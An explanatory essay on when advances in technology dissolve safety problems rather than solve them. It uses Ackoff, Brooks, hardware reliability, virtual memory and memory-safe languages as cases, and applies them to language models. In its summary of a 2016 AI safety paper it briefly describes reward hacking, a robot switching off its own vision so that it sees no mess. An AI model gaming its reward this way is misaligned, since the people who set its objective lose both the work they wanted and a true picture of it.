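# When Advances in Capability Dissolve Safety Problems Instead of Solving Them

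## What it means for a safety problem to dissolve

A safety problem dissolves when the technology changes so that the conditions that produced the problem no longer exist. Solving a problem means finding a method that handles it while those conditions remain. Both have happened often in the history of computing. The distinction matters for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, because AI systems change quickly and a researcher may spend years on a fault that only one generation of systems has. Other faults recur in every generation, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind a fault is.

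The word "dissolve", in this sense, is associated with Russell Ackoff, an American management theorist who helped to found operations research as an academic subject. Ackoff (1999), in *Re-Creating the Corporation*, listed four ways of treating a problem. Absolution means ignoring it in the hope that "it will take care of itself". Resolution means doing something that gives a good enough outcome, mostly by experience, trial and error and common sense. Solution means reaching "the best possible outcome", or coming close, through experiment and quantitative analysis. Dissolution means redesigning "either the entity that has the problem or mess, or its environment" so that the problem goes away. (A "mess" is Ackoff's term for a set of problems that act on one another.)

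Ackoff illustrated all four with one example. In the 1950s the appliance division of General Electric had to build every refrigerator model in two versions, one with the door hinged on the left and one on the right. The share of buyers who wanted each version varied by market and by year, so the company kept running out of one while the other piled up, and customers who could not get the version they wanted tended to switch brands. For years General Electric ignored the problem, and it got worse. Then the company asked its salesmen to forecast sales of each version by area, but their forecasts were often badly wrong. Management scientists produced statistical forecasts, which were better but still not accurate enough. Finally the company developed a door that could hang on either side, so nobody had to forecast the mix any more, and owners who moved house could rehang the door.

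In *Discontinuous Improvement*, Ackoff (2005) distinguishes solving a problem, which changes the effects of an undesirable cause, from dissolving it, which removes the cause and therefore its effects. One of his examples is a safety problem. Old matchbooks carried an instruction to close the cover before striking, because a spark could set off the remaining matches. Manufacturers later moved the abrasive strip to the back, which protected even people who didn't read the warning or didn't always obey it.

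Ackoff thought dissolving a problem was the best way to treat it. He said so in *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, published in The Systems Thinker, and *Problem Dissolving*, a chapter of the book *Idealized Design*, ranks the four treatments in "a hierarchy of value" with dissolution at the top. The ranking needs some care when applied to safety, because Ackoff had in mind a designer who redesigns a system to remove a problem. Technology often changes for other reasons, such as speed or cost, and an old problem disappears as a by-product. In that case, perhaps nobody has checked what new problems the design introduced.

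A further trap is to treat a problem as dissolved because the complaints have stopped. In another of Ackoff's stories, tenants of an office building complained about slow elevators, and engineers found no acceptable way to speed them up. A psychologist suggested putting mirrors in the lobbies to give people something to look at, and the complaints stopped. Ackoff counts this problem as dissolved, which is right if the problem was boredom. But the mirrors did not shorten the wait, which could have been the problem if the building had been a hospital.

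### Essential and accidental difficulty

Computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) made a related distinction for software in *No Silver Bullet*, using two terms from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are "inherent in the nature of the software" and lie in deciding what the program must do and fitting its concepts together. Accidental difficulties accompany the making of software at a given time but are not inherent in it. They lie in expressing those decisions in a programming language and making the result work within the limits of a particular machine.

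High-level programming languages are Brooks's main example of removing accidental difficulty. Before them, programmers had to think about bits, registers and channels, which were not part of the problem they were working on. Brooks says most observers credited the languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But software also has to fit interfaces and rules set by outside institutions, and this complexity "cannot be simplified out by any redesign of the software alone".

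If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, removing that fraction speeds the work up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Removing half the work doubles the speed. A tenfold speedup requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was that high.

Ackoff classified the ways people respond to a problem, while Brooks classified difficulties by their source. Brooks was also measuring labour, not harm, and he treated the software's surroundings as fixed, whereas Ackoff allowed a designer to change them. A program that calculates income tax has to follow the tax code no matter how the program is written, so for Brooks the difficulty of following it is essential. On Ackoff's scheme, a legislature could dissolve much of that difficulty by simplifying the tax code.

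Dan Luu, a programmer, attacked the distinction in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020). He argues that Brooks mistook the limits of 1986 tools for limits inherent in programming. Brooks thought languages had already delivered most of their gains and that faster machines would not help programmers much. Yet a decade later, the 1,400 developers on Microsoft's Windows 2000 team could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, because their tools for combining work were poor and their machines were slow. Better tools and hardware later removed much of these limits. Luu also describes data analysis that is now routine but that nobody in 1986 would have considered attempting, because the storage and computing power were out of reach.

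The cases show that Brooks misjudged which complexity is essential. Luu goes further and concludes that essential complexity is a meaningless idea for any problem worth discussing. That seems too strong, because the tax program still has to contain the tax rules. But a difficulty can look inherent because everyone looking at it knows only one kind of tool.

### Artifacts, structural problems and the replacement test

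An artifact is a problem that a particular design feature causes and that goes away when engineers replace the feature. A structural problem follows from the task, from people's incentives or from an adversary, and so appears in every design that does the job. The replacement test is a way of sorting problems into these two kinds. It asks whether a failure would remain if engineers swapped one design feature and kept the task the same. With the refrigerators as the worked case, it runs like this:

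1. State the task without mentioning the design. (Supply each buyer at once with a refrigerator that opens the right way.)
2. Describe the failure as an event that someone could observe. (A buyer wants a left-hinged door, the shop has only right-hinged ones, and the buyer leaves.)
3. Pick one design feature that might be responsible. (The fixed hinge.)
4. Imagine, or better still build, a design in which something else does that feature's job. Leave the task, the incentives and any adversary as they were.
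5. See whether the failure still happens. If it stops, it was an artifact of that feature. If it continues, go back to step 3 and try another feature.
6. If the failure survives every replacement that still does the job, call it structural, and say for which class of designs.

General Electric could also run out of refrigerators altogether. The reversible door does not help with this, because the company still has to guess how many refrigerators people will buy. The shortage looks structural for any manufacturer that builds stock before orders arrive. A factory that built each refrigerator to order would not have to guess how much stock to build, but most customers were unwilling to wait. Whether the shortage is structural therefore depends on whether the task includes supplying refrigerators immediately. A problem is always structural relative to a class of designs and a fixed task, and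 a claim that leaves out either one is hard to check.

The test can go wrong at step 6, because the list of replacements includes only those someone has thought of. This is Luu's complaint against Brooks. Occasionally a mathematical proof settles the matter by covering every design in a class. The test can also go wrong at step 4, because it is easy to make a failure disappear by dropping part of the task without saying so, as with a car that never hits anyone because it cannot move.

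### Two causes and four outcomes

A problem can dissolve because the same design becomes more capable, meaning better at performing tasks in general. Luu cites the programmer James Hague's observation that writing a spellchecker was a serious engineering problem in the mid-1980s because computers were so slow. Faster computers of the same basic kind removed that problem. A problem can also dissolve because a different design replaces the old one, as with the reversible door, or with programming languages that make certain memory bugs impossible to write.

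The reason a safety problem dissolved affects what to expect afterwards. If the system merely got better at its job, failures tend to become rarer without stopping, and people who see the improvement give it harder jobs, on which it may fail again. If the failure depended on a design feature that has been removed, it cannot happen unless someone brings the feature back. Growing capability can also make a problem worse, if the problem comes from what the system is able to do. Capability gains and design changes often arrive together, and it then takes some work to tell which of them removed the problem.

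After such a change, a feared problem may have vanished, moved, persisted or worsened. The left-and-right inventory problem vanished. Computing power is no longer the obstacle in Luu's data analysis, but some of the difficulty moved to the software, where Luu has to keep over a hundred details of two tools in mind to get an answer. The tax program's obligation to match the tax code persists. In Ackoff's example of a problem that worsened, the United States added highways while congestion and air pollution increased. People can easily mistake a problem that has moved for one that has vanished if they look only where it used to occur.

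### How a current language model is made

Applying the test to AI requires knowing which features a designer could replace. Most of the AI systems at issue today are built around a language model, which learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer and act. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building such a model. Most leading models share an architecture called the transformer. A model's architecture is its parts, how they connect and what form information takes inside it. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

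The model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, which are often parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large amount of mostly human text, predicting each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights. The usual penalty for one prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. To lower the average penalty over trillions of tokens, the model has to learn grammar, facts and much else that helps with prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds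 of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful.

Developers then train the base model further. They may show it examples of good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. In one version, the reward reflects human preferences between answers. In another, common for mathematics and programming, a program checks whether the answer is right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used.

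Current developers describe the same broad sequence. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training material. After pretraining, Anthropic trained the model further towards the values in a written "constitution". OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), attributes that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and advertises its skill at using computers and browsers.

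That last use makes the model an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a file system or email. The software around the model is called scaffolding. Typically, the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model decides what to do next. Developers could change almost any of this. For example, they could feed the model single characters instead of tokens, score it on something else, or let it see less of what its tools return. People would still want their questions answered and their tasks done.

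### What researchers expected in 2016

A dated list of worries gives the test something to work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
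- **Reward hacking:** a robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess switches off its own vision. More generally, a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, though people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
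- **Distributional shift:** habits the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues grouped the problems by cause, which implies that greater capability would help with some more than others. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so on this account a better learner does not help. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift arise under a correct objective, when the system has poor data or too weak a model of the world, and would disappear if its beliefs were perfect. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer can judge the system's behaviour correctly but doing so often is impractical.

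The paper took its examples from reinforcement-learning agents and from supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples. It noted that some of the problems make sense only for reinforcement learning, which means they depend on a design feature. It nevertheless said that similar issues would probably arise in other kinds of AI, and it predicted that the problems would matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous. The transformer was not published until the following year.

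## Unreliable hardware and scarce memory: problems that vanished and came back in new forms

Early computers had parts that kept failing and too little memory for the programs people wanted to run. By about 1970, better components and automatic memory management had largely removed both problems for most users. The memory problem returned within a few years of its supposed disappearance, when operators began to run several programs on one machine. Component failure is now a daily expense again for companies that train large AI models.

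### Seventeen thousand vacuum tubes

ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and dedicated in February 1946, did its arithmetic with vacuum tubes. A tube is a glass bulb in which a hot filament gives off electrons and a control voltage switches the current on or off. Like light bulbs, tubes wear out. The Army's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, compiled in December 1955, lists 17,468 tubes in ENIAC, though other Army histories give a round 19,000. Thousands of parts had to work at once for a calculation to come out right.

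ENIAC's chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, designed the machine around its unreliable vacuum tubes. Tubes tend to fail either very early or very late in their lives, so Eckert used only tubes that had already run long enough to get past the early failures, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*. The circuits ran at about a quarter of the tubes' normal voltage, which kept them cooler, and technicians could quickly replace faulty plug-in units. The machine still lost a tube every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC*, but the maintenance team eventually could fix a fault in 15 minutes.

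ENIAC's trouble came more from the number of its tubes than from their quality. If one of 17,468 tubes failed every 24 to 48 hours, the tubes averaged 420,000 to 840,000 hours of operation per failure, or roughly 48 to 96 years. This is the failure rate of a stock that technicians kept renewing, and no single tube would have lasted that long.

*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) describes ENIAC's first years at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground as difficult, with long stoppages and short error-free runs, and a marked improvement by February 1949. Tube failures caused 90 percent of the interruptions, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Historical Monograph, Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). The Army began life-testing tubes in 1950, and engineers eventually removed about 3,000 from the design. Even so, in 1955 ENIAC averaged 5.6 hours between errors and gave 113 good hours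 out of 164 attempted each week. The Army switched it off that October because newer machines cost much less to run.

EDVAC, one of those newer machines, instead had two arithmetic units that did each calculation at the same time, and it halted if they disagreed. With only two units, a disagreement shows that something has gone wrong but not which unit is right.

### Von Neumann's majority vote

A machine with three copies of a component can take the majority answer and keep working when one copy is wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the limits of this method in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 that was published in 1956.

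Suppose each copy gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, and the copies fail independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. If three copies each err once in 100 times, the system errs about once in 3,400.

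This assumes that the part that counts the votes never fails. Von Neumann did not allow himself that assumption, because the voter is also made of unreliable parts. If the voter reverses its answer with probability *ε*, the error becomes

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *ε* and *p* both at 0.01, the result is about 0.0103, slightly worse than a single copy with no voter. Voting still helps in a long calculation because it stops errors from accumulating from one stage to the next. Von Neumann showed that if *ε* is below one-sixth, repeated voting holds the error near a stable level a little above *ε*. If *ε* is one-sixth or more, the error approaches one-half, however good the inputs were.

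Von Neumann's first construction for turning this into a complete machine roughly tripled the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, parts for each original one, which is more than the figure he gave for the number of electrons in the universe.

His second scheme, multiplexing, replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7 percent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, another layer of parts pushes the bundle back towards one extreme or the other. With parts that err once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 percent of the time, while a bundle of 10,000 does so fewer than three times in 10 billion. But for a computer with 2,500 tubes, each operating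 once every 5 microseconds, von Neumann calculated that eight hours between errors would require replacing every wire with a bundle of 14,000. He called such techniques "impractical for present technologies of componentry".

Von Neumann had shown that a machine could be more reliable than its parts, which is a solution in the sense used here. Nobody had to build his design, because real tubes erred far less often than once in 200 operations. By 1955 EDVAC, with 3,563 tubes, averaged eight hours between errors with nothing more elaborate than a duplicate arithmetic unit. Industry mostly made better parts instead of using von Neumann's method.

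Voting also depends on the copies failing independently. If three copies of a circuit have the same design mistake, they will all give the same wrong answer, and voting will not correct it.

### The tyranny of numbers

The transistor, a solid piece of semiconductor with no filament to burn out, replaced the tube during the 1950s. By 1960 new computer designs used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. Bell Labs built an early transistor computer, TRADIC, for the US Air Force in 1954, using about 700 transistors and 10,000 diodes (parts that let current flow one way). Only 17 of these devices failed in two years of continuous running, according to CED Magic's *CED in the History of Media Technology*, a hobbyist's site and so a weak source. If the figure is right, there were about 11 million hours of operation per failure, averaged across the devices, which is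 at least 13 times better than ENIAC's tubes.

Engineers used the improvement to design bigger machines, and the problem moved from the parts to the connections between them. Jack Morton, a vice president of Bell Labs, called this the "tyranny of numbers" in 1957. He wrote that complex digital systems needed hundreds, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of electronic devices (quoted in a Kansas State University course). Workers had to solder these together by hand, which raised costs, slowed production and added many places where a circuit could fail (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Charles Phipps, a veteran of the chip maker Texas Instruments, recalled in his 2008 talk *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit* that Morton also blamed the many different materials that met at each joint and the loosely controlled processes for making them. Morton expected equipment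 to fail more and more often.

The arithmetic supports Morton. If each joint is bad with probability *q*, and a machine needs all *M* of its joints, the machine works with probability (1 − *q*)ᴹ. Say one joint in 100,000 is bad. A machine with 10,000 joints then works about 90 percent of the time, and one with 100,000 joints about 37 percent. (The same formula turns up in arguments about errors compounding in long stretches of AI-generated text.)

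Most of the programmes that tried to fix this made the separate parts smaller or easier to assemble. The existing approaches all combined different materials and manufacturing processes. Jack Kilby, who had joined Texas Instruments in May 1958, wanted fewer of both, as he explains in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities* (2000). Resistors and capacitors made from semiconductor were worse and more expensive than ordinary ones, but if every part could be made of the same material, a factory could make them all in a single piece of it. Kilby wrote this down on 24 July 1958 and had a working circuit on 12 September. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon showed a better way to connect the parts, with metal laid over an insulating layer on the chip's surface.

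An integrated circuit removes the hand-soldered joints between components, so by the replacement test, failures of those joints were artifacts of building circuits from separate parts. Engineers also can't estimate a chip's failure rate just by counting its transistors. A chip with 10,000 transistors does not fail 10,000 times as often as a single packaged transistor, because the factory forms the transistors and their connections together and tests them as a unit.

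Few people at the time expected this to work. Critics argued that factories would never produce enough working chips, at a time when fewer than one in ten manufactured transistors worked properly. They also pointed out that semiconductors made poor resistors. Kilby recalls that these arguments were hard to answer because "they were basically true". In 1960, Texas Instruments was selling two to six units a month of its first evaluation circuit, according to Phipps. The critics had described the technology of 1959 accurately, but manufacturing steadily improved. Acceptance came with those improvements and with two large government projects, the Minuteman missile and the Apollo moon programme. Chips went from about a dozen components to 10,000 by 1970, and to more than 100 million by the time of Kilby's lecture.

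Redundancy survived where failure was intolerable or repair was impossible. The guidance computer of the Saturn V moon rocket, for example, used circuits in triplicate and took the majority output. Most other computers did not need redundancy, and when an ordinary user in the 1990s lost work to a crash, the cause was usually software.

### Why the failures came back

Better parts lengthen the time between failures, and more parts shorten it. If each part has a mean life of *L* hours and fails at a constant rate, it has a chance of about 1/*L* of failing in any given hour. With *N* independent parts, failures arrive at a rate of *N*/*L* per hour. A machine that stops when any one of them fails therefore stops, on average, every

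*L*/*N* hours.

A thousandfold improvement in *L* disappears if *N* also grows a thousandfold.

This formula applies again to training a large language model, which runs on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Usually, each GPU processes its share of the data, and all of them must combine their results before any can begin the next step, so one failed GPU stops the rest.

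Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* documents 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run stopped about every 3.1 hours on average. Multiplying by 16,384 gives *L* ≈ 51,000 hours per GPU, which attributes every interruption to the GPUs, including those caused by the network or software. That is nearly six years, so a person using one such GPU might never see it fail.

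ENIAC averaged 5.6 hours between errors in its last year. That figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the three hours for the Llama 3 machine, which did far more work in that time. Still, almost 70 years of progress in components had produced more computing rather than longer runs.

Meta's run survived failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training, at intervals. After a failure, engineers or automatic software swap out the faulty machine, and every GPU restarts from the last checkpoint. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. In 1974 John Young derived an approximate best interval, √(2*δM*), where *δ* is the time to save a checkpoint and *M* is the mean time between failures. With that interval, the fraction of time lost is about √(2*δ*/*M*), not counting restarts.

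If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, which is about Llama 3's rate, the best interval between saves is 19 minutes, and about 10 percent of the time is lost. With four times as many GPUs, failures come every 46 minutes and the loss doubles to 21 percent, unless engineers make saving faster. For Llama 3, Meta reported more than 90 percent effective training time, and only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work.

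The following year, Meta published a longer study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), which covered 11 months on two clusters of an older type of GPU. One cluster had about 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day, with eight GPUs in each server. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours, and one on 131,072 GPUs about every 14 minutes. The 1.8-hour interval is shorter than Llama 3's at the same size, so *L* varies between installations. The 14-minute figure is a projection that assumes reliability doesn't improve as clusters grow.

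How much computing time these failures waste depends on how quickly the system recovers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97 percent of the time. Machines still fail, but software that quickly finds the faulty one keeps most failures from wasting much time. Component failure is a problem that largely dissolved for small machines but that engineers have had to solve again for large ones.

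### Faults that give no warning

Checkpoints help only if someone knows a failure has happened. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without crashing or signalling an error, so the program continues with the bad value.

Two papers in 2021 persuaded much of the industry that this was a practical problem. In *Cores That Don't Count*, Hochschild, Turner, Mogul and colleagues at Google reported finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. (A core is one of the units in a processor that carry out instructions.) These cores miscalculated only some operations, often only under particular conditions, and some became faulty after long service. One core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the error when decrypting it, so a test run entirely on that core would have passed. Decrypting the same data on any other core produced gibberish.

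*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, describes how a faulty processor core in one machine caused files to go missing. Software that decompressed files first calculated how large each would be. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1⁵² right. When a file's calculated size was zero, the software treated it as empty and skipped it, and people eventually noticed the gaps in a database. To find the cause, engineers had to reduce a large data-processing job to a few instructions. They found hundreds of processors with similar faults across Meta's fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines.

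The Google group observed that the obvious way to detect such errors is to do everything twice, and that correcting them automatically might mean doing everything three times. EDVAC used the first method and von Neumann proposed the second, but both are too expensive to use throughout ordinary computing. Companies mostly test their processors periodically and check selected calculations instead.

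A single corrupted number spreads unusually far in AI training. When GPUs train copies of the same model, they average their proposed changes to its weights, so an error on one GPU enters every copy at the next step. In its 2023 Gemini technical report, Google wrote that it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Its engineers scanned idle machines for bad chips and made the computation repeatable so they could rerun a suspicious step and compare the results. Meta attributed only 6 of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, but that count includes only detected cases.

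In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei, Lausen and colleagues measured the effect directly by pairing machines known to produce such errors with healthy ones. They fixed the order of every calculation so that two healthy machines would give identical results and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. They compared each pair's results inside individual parts of the model, after one update of the weights, and over a stretch of training.

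The errors in any one step were mostly small relative to the values they disturbed. Over many steps, however, the weights drifted away from those of the healthy run. The machines varied a good deal, and on some the training penalty jumped suddenly. Different weights don't necessarily mean a worse model, since two healthy runs given the same data in different orders would also end up with different weights. It is more worrying that an engineer watching only the average penalty could miss the drift.

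Silent corruption is worse in one respect, because it is harder to detect. ENIAC's operators could find and replace a burned-out tube, but a mercurial core may pass its tests for months. The chance that any one computer has such a core is also so low that few people have reason to look.

### Programs too big for memory

A program's instructions and data have to be in main memory before the processor can use them. Early main memories were tiny, but computers also had larger, much slower storage on magnetic drums and later on disks. Programmers therefore used overlays, which meant dividing a program into sections, keeping most of them in the slower storage, and loading each one over another that had finished running.

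Suppose a memory holds 10,000 words (a word is the unit the machine handles at once) and a program needs 16,000: 4,000 for a main section, 6,000 for reading data and 6,000 for calculation. The main and reading sections fill the memory. When the reading is done, the program loads the calculation section over the reading section. This works well if the program rarely switches between the two. If the calculation needs new data every few moments, the machine spends its time copying sections back and forth.

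The high-level languages that Brooks praised made the overlay problem worse, because programmers used them to write larger and more complex programs. In a survey of the field, the computer scientist Peter Denning (1970) writes that by the late 1950s a poor overlay strategy could greatly reduce a program's efficiency.

Around 1961 several groups made the process automatic, as Canisius' *Basic Concepts of Virtual Memory* relates. In virtual memory, the programmer writes as if the machine had one large memory, and the computer decides what to keep in the real one. Most systems divide both into blocks of a fixed size called pages. With pages of 1,000 words, it works like this:

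1. The program asks for word 3,217, which is word 217 of page 3.
2. The hardware looks up page 3 in a table. If the page is in memory, say in block 8, the hardware fetches word 8,217.
3. If the page is absent, the hardware interrupts the program. This event is a page fault.
4. The operating system chooses a page to remove, saves it if it has changed, and loads page 3 in its place.
5. The operating system updates the table, and the program repeats its request without any sign that it had to wait.

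Manchester University's Atlas computer was one of the first to let programmers treat main memory and a drum as a single store. Its main memory held 16,384 words and its drum held 98,304.

Whether a machine could manage memory as well as a good programmer was a serious question, because a programmer knows what the program will do next, while an operating system can only predict it from what the program has done so far. David Sayre of IBM weighed the evidence in 1969 in *Is automatic "folding" of programs efficient enough to displace manual?* "Folding" was his word for fitting a large program into a small memory. He drew on measurements by Brawn and colleagues and by Nelson on an experimental machine at IBM's research centre. The machine loaded pages only when a program needed them, so automatic folding could be compared with folding by hand. The test was demanding because the machine's memory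 was so much faster than its storage that every wrong prediction caused a long delay.

Sayre concluded that the automatic system performed satisfactorily under the conditions tested, "given some care in use". Later histories often overstate this result as a clear victory for virtual memory. Apart from speed, Sayre also objected that folding by hand means deciding how to cut up a program before anyone knows what else will be running or how much memory will be free. Sayre traced several of the important troubles of computing at the time to this, and expected automatic folding to become a normal part of most systems, as it did.

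Programmers with virtual memory no longer have to write overlays, but they still need care to avoid running into the limits of physical memory. For example, a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns might be stored row by row, with one row to a page, on a machine whose physical memory holds 100 pages. A program that adds up the table row by row loads each page once, for 1,000 page faults. A program that adds it up column by column needs a different page for every number. If the system always removes the least recently used page, each page is gone before the program returns to it, and the same sum causes a million page faults.

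### Thrashing and the working set

A harder failure appeared when operators put several programs, or jobs, in memory at once so that one could run while another waited for a page. Adding jobs kept the processor busier up to a point, but beyond it performance collapsed and the machine spent nearly all its time moving pages. Engineers called this thrashing.

Denning explained it in two papers in 1968. At any moment a program uses only some of its pages, and it tends to keep using them for a while. Its working set is the pages it has used in its last *τ* units of running time. If the last five requests were for pages 2, 3, 2, 7 and 3, then with *τ* = 5 the working set is pages 2, 3 and 7. A program rarely causes page faults if its working set is in memory, but otherwise causes them continually.

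The trouble starts when the working sets of the running jobs add up to more than the memory. If the memory holds 100 pages and each job has a working set of 30, three jobs need 90 pages and run smoothly. A fourth raises the total to 120. If the four share the memory equally, each has 25 pages and lacks 5 that it is about to use. Loading one of those pages pushes out another that some job will soon need. All four jobs slow down, including the three that were running well before.

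The collapse is sudden because storage is so slow. If a fraction *m* of a job's requests cause a page fault, and loading a page takes as long as *T* ordinary requests, then the job does useful work for a fraction 1/(1 + *mT*) of the time. If *T* is 10,000, a job with one fault in 100,000 requests runs 91 percent of the time. With one fault in 1,000, it runs 9 percent of the time, even though the page it needs is already in memory for 99.9 percent of requests. Other jobs could use the processor in the meantime, but they are waiting too, often for the same drum or disk. A simple operating system could make things worse by admitting another job because the processor is idle.

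When jobs need 120 pages and memory holds only 100, a better rule for choosing which page to remove can't make them fit. Denning's remedy was to limit the load by estimating each job's working set from its recent behaviour and starting a job only if its working set fits alongside the others. In the example, the fourth job waits until one of the first three has finished, and all four will probably be done sooner than if they had run together. Virtual memory had dissolved the chore of writing overlays, but any machine whose active jobs needed more memory than it had would still run short, and somebody had to manage that shortage.

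Both improvements had limits that a user could go for years without reaching. Reliable chips make failure a minor problem when *L*/*N* is much longer than the job, and virtual memory makes program size a minor problem when the working sets fit in memory. Testing one computer, or one program on an otherwise empty machine, would not have revealed either limit. People reached them by using the new technology to attempt more than the old technology had allowed.

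## Memory bugs and SQL injection: errors made impossible to write

Virtual memory spared programmers from deciding which parts of a program to keep in memory, but it did not stop a program from writing to the wrong place in its own memory. For decades, attackers have used such mistakes to take over computers, and programmers mostly fixed the bugs one at a time. Newer languages make most of these bugs impossible to write, and a change in how programs send requests to databases did much the same for SQL injection, another common fault.

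### Twenty bytes in a space for sixteen

Suppose a program in C, the language of most operating system kernels, reserves 16 bytes for a customer's name, at one byte per plain letter, and stores the account number in the next four. A visitor types the letter A 20 times. C does not compare the length of the input with the size of the space, so unless the programmer wrote that check, the program copies all 20 bytes and the last four overwrite the account number, an error called a buffer overflow. The computer stores each A as 65, and four such bytes read together make 1,094,795,585, which the program then uses as the account number.

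If the neighbouring bytes hold the address of the next instruction to run, an attacker can choose extra bytes that replace it with the address of instructions hidden in the input.

A programmer can solve any one overflow by adding the missing check, but a large program copies data in thousands of places. Google (2024) describes three generations of responses. Companies first patched bugs after someone reported them. Then they added defences that make bugs harder to exploit, such as a secret value next to the return address that changes if an overflow overwrites it. Later they tried to find bugs before attackers did, often by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of malformed input. All three helped, but the work never ended, and people still found vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed code.

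The team behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, ran its tests with a memory checker on every change and fuzzed around the clock. A single release still had to fix a long list of crashes, leaks and out-of-bounds writes. Bun (2026) explains that the team could have kept fixing such bugs "one-off in perpetuity", but decided to move to Rust from Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

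### What Rust rules out

Rust is a memory-safe language, which means its rules keep a program from accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. A Rust program can't copy 20 bytes into a 16-byte space, for example. If both lengths are set in the source code, the compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) rejects the program. If the bytes come from a visitor, their length isn't known until they arrive, so a check at run time stops the program before it writes out of bounds. The crash can still do harm, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the machine.

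A second family of memory errors involves time. A program gives back a piece of memory, another part of the program stores something else there, and the first part goes on using the old address. Rust's ownership rules catch this at compile time:

1. Every value has exactly one owner, which is usually a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory, once.
2. Passing the value on can transfer ownership. The compiler then rejects any later use of the old variable.
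3. Other code may borrow the value. At any moment there can be many borrowers that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but not both.
4. No borrower may outlast the value.

Suppose a program holds a reference to the third item in a list and then adds an item to the end. If the list has outgrown its space, the program moves it somewhere bigger, and the reference now points at memory the list no longer uses. A C compiler accepts this code, but a Rust compiler rejects it under the third rule, because adding an item changes the list while the reference is still in use. One of the bugs on Bun's list was of this type.

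The compiler accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some that would have worked. In return, code that compiles is memory-safe if neither it nor its dependencies use a feature called "unsafe" (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*).

Programmers use unsafe blocks to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system, is in unsafe blocks. Google nearly shipped a buffer overflow in one of them, in a library that decodes images, but engineers caught it. Even if it had shipped, Android's memory allocator would have turned the overflow into a crash, because it surrounds large allocations with memory that programs can't access.

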